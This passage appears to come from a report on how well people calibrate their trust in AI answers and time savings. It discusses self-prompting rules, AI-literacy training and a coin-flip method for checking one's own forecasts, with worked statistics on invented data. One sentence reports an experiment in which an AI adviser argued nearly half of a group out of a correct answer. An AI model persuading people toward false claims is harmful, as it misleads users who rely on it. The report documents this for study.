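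Some proposals rely on users to prompt themselves. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, worry that people's beliefs and habits shift gradually over many conversations with an AI, without their noticing. They suggest simple rules for four moments, but report no experiment on them:

- Before starting, decide whether the AI is serving as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and plan to consult an independent source if the decision has real consequences.
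- On feeling very confident, or finding an answer unusually persuasive, ask for the strongest counterargument.
- On noticing that one keeps rephrasing the same question, pause or look at the subject more broadly.
- Before acting, make an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and delay a high-stakes decision.

The rule about confidence could easily backfire. In the law school test described earlier, people were slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so the rule would apply at least as often to right answers as to wrong ones. A language model can also argue well for a false claim. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI adviser talked nearly half of the participants in one group out of a correct answer. A counterargument may still be useful if the person can check it rather than rely on how persuasive it is.

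The last rule is more promising because it depends on the stakes and not on how sure a person feels. It is also consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a ten-minute check was worthwhile only for errors that would take more than about two hours to fix.

### Does AI-literacy training improve calibration?

A course on AI could teach people how language models work, how to write better prompts or how to recognise mistakes. Learning the first two may make people more confident without making them any better at recognising mistakes.

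In the consulting experiment described earlier, a short introduction to prompting didn't help people with the business case that GPT-4 could not solve. According to Boston Consulting Group, the introduction also covered GPT-4's limitations, but even consultants warned about wrong answers did not challenge its output. A longer course with practice in finding errors might do better. Fernandes and colleagues found a link between claimed technical understanding and overestimated scores, but it is too weak to show whether such a course would help.

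Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which cognitive forcing during a diagnosis improved doctors' accuracy more than teaching them about reasoning errors beforehand. The comparison with AI use is loose, but someone who knows that people trust fluent answers too much can still make the same mistake.

None of this shows whether AI-literacy training improves calibration. To find out, researchers could train a random half of a group and then have everyone rate their confidence in a mixture of right and wrong AI outputs. If the trained people were less confident than the untrained people in all the outputs, the training would have taught general distrust. If they were less confident mainly in the wrong ones, it would have improved their judgement.

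Until someone does this, practice on real examples with the answers seems likely to help more than lectures about how models work. Feedback improved people's calibration in Ma and colleagues' experiments, and it taught people to distrust a bad adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But practice examples go out of date, so a team that trains on last year's AI errors may learn to look for mistakes the current model no longer makes.

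### Testing one's own forecasts

A person can get feedback on her own work by running a small version of METR's trial:

1. List 20 tasks that she wants to do anyway and would be willing to do either way.
2. For each task, forecast the time with AI and the time without it.
3. Flip a coin for each task to decide whether to use AI, and don't change the result afterwards.
4. Record the time she spends, including prompting and checking. After a few weeks, add the time spent on later corrections.
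5. Divide each actual time by the forecast for working without AI, and compare the two groups.

Tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task matters because people otherwise choose AI for particular kinds of task. Someone who used it only when stuck would be using it on tasks that are slow with or without AI. Forecasting how long each task will take helps because one group may happen to get longer tasks. Recording later corrections keeps a quick but faulty result from counting as a success.

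Suppose the coin gives her ten tasks of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Actual time as a percentage of the forecast without AI | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 90, 100, 120, 160, 200 | 79% |
| Without AI | 50, 60, 70, 80, 100, 110, 130, 150, 200, 250 | 106% |

The typical value is the geometric mean, in which taking half as long and taking twice as long cancel out. Dividing 79 by 106 gives about 0.75, so a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes about 75 minutes with it.

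The results vary so much from task to task that this estimate is very uncertain. The logarithms of the percentages have a standard deviation of about 0.56, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$75 \times e^{\pm 2.1 \times 0.56 \times \sqrt{1/10 + 1/10}} \approx 44 \text{ to } 127 \text{ minutes}$$

If she had forecast 30 minutes, more than three times as fast as without AI, the experiment would show that she was wrong. It wouldn't reveal an error in a forecast of 60 minutes, because 60 is well inside the interval. But if the true figure is 75, she would expect to save 40 minutes and actually save 25. She can't even be sure that AI saves her any time, since the interval includes 100.

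Even with 246 tasks, METR's interval was 37 percentage points wide. Someone would need about 100 tasks to tell an average of 60 minutes from one of 75, and their AI model would probably change before they finished.

A team can collect results faster. If ten people each did 20 tasks with the same average result and the same variation, their interval would run from about 64 to 88 minutes. That would be enough to show that a team forecast of 60 minutes was too low, but not which members were wrong.

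The team could also learn where AI helps, which is more useful than knowing the average saving. It could divide the 200 tasks into a half where people had forecast a large saving and a half where they had forecast a small one. Suppose tasks in the first half take 55 minutes with AI for every 100 minutes without it, and tasks in the second half take 100. If each half has 50 tasks done with AI and 50 done without it, the intervals around those figures would be roughly 44 to 69 and 80 to 125 minutes. The team would then have good evidence that its members can tell which tasks suit AI. It could keep using AI where they forecast a large saving and, for other tasks, choose whichever way produces fewer errors or takes less effort.
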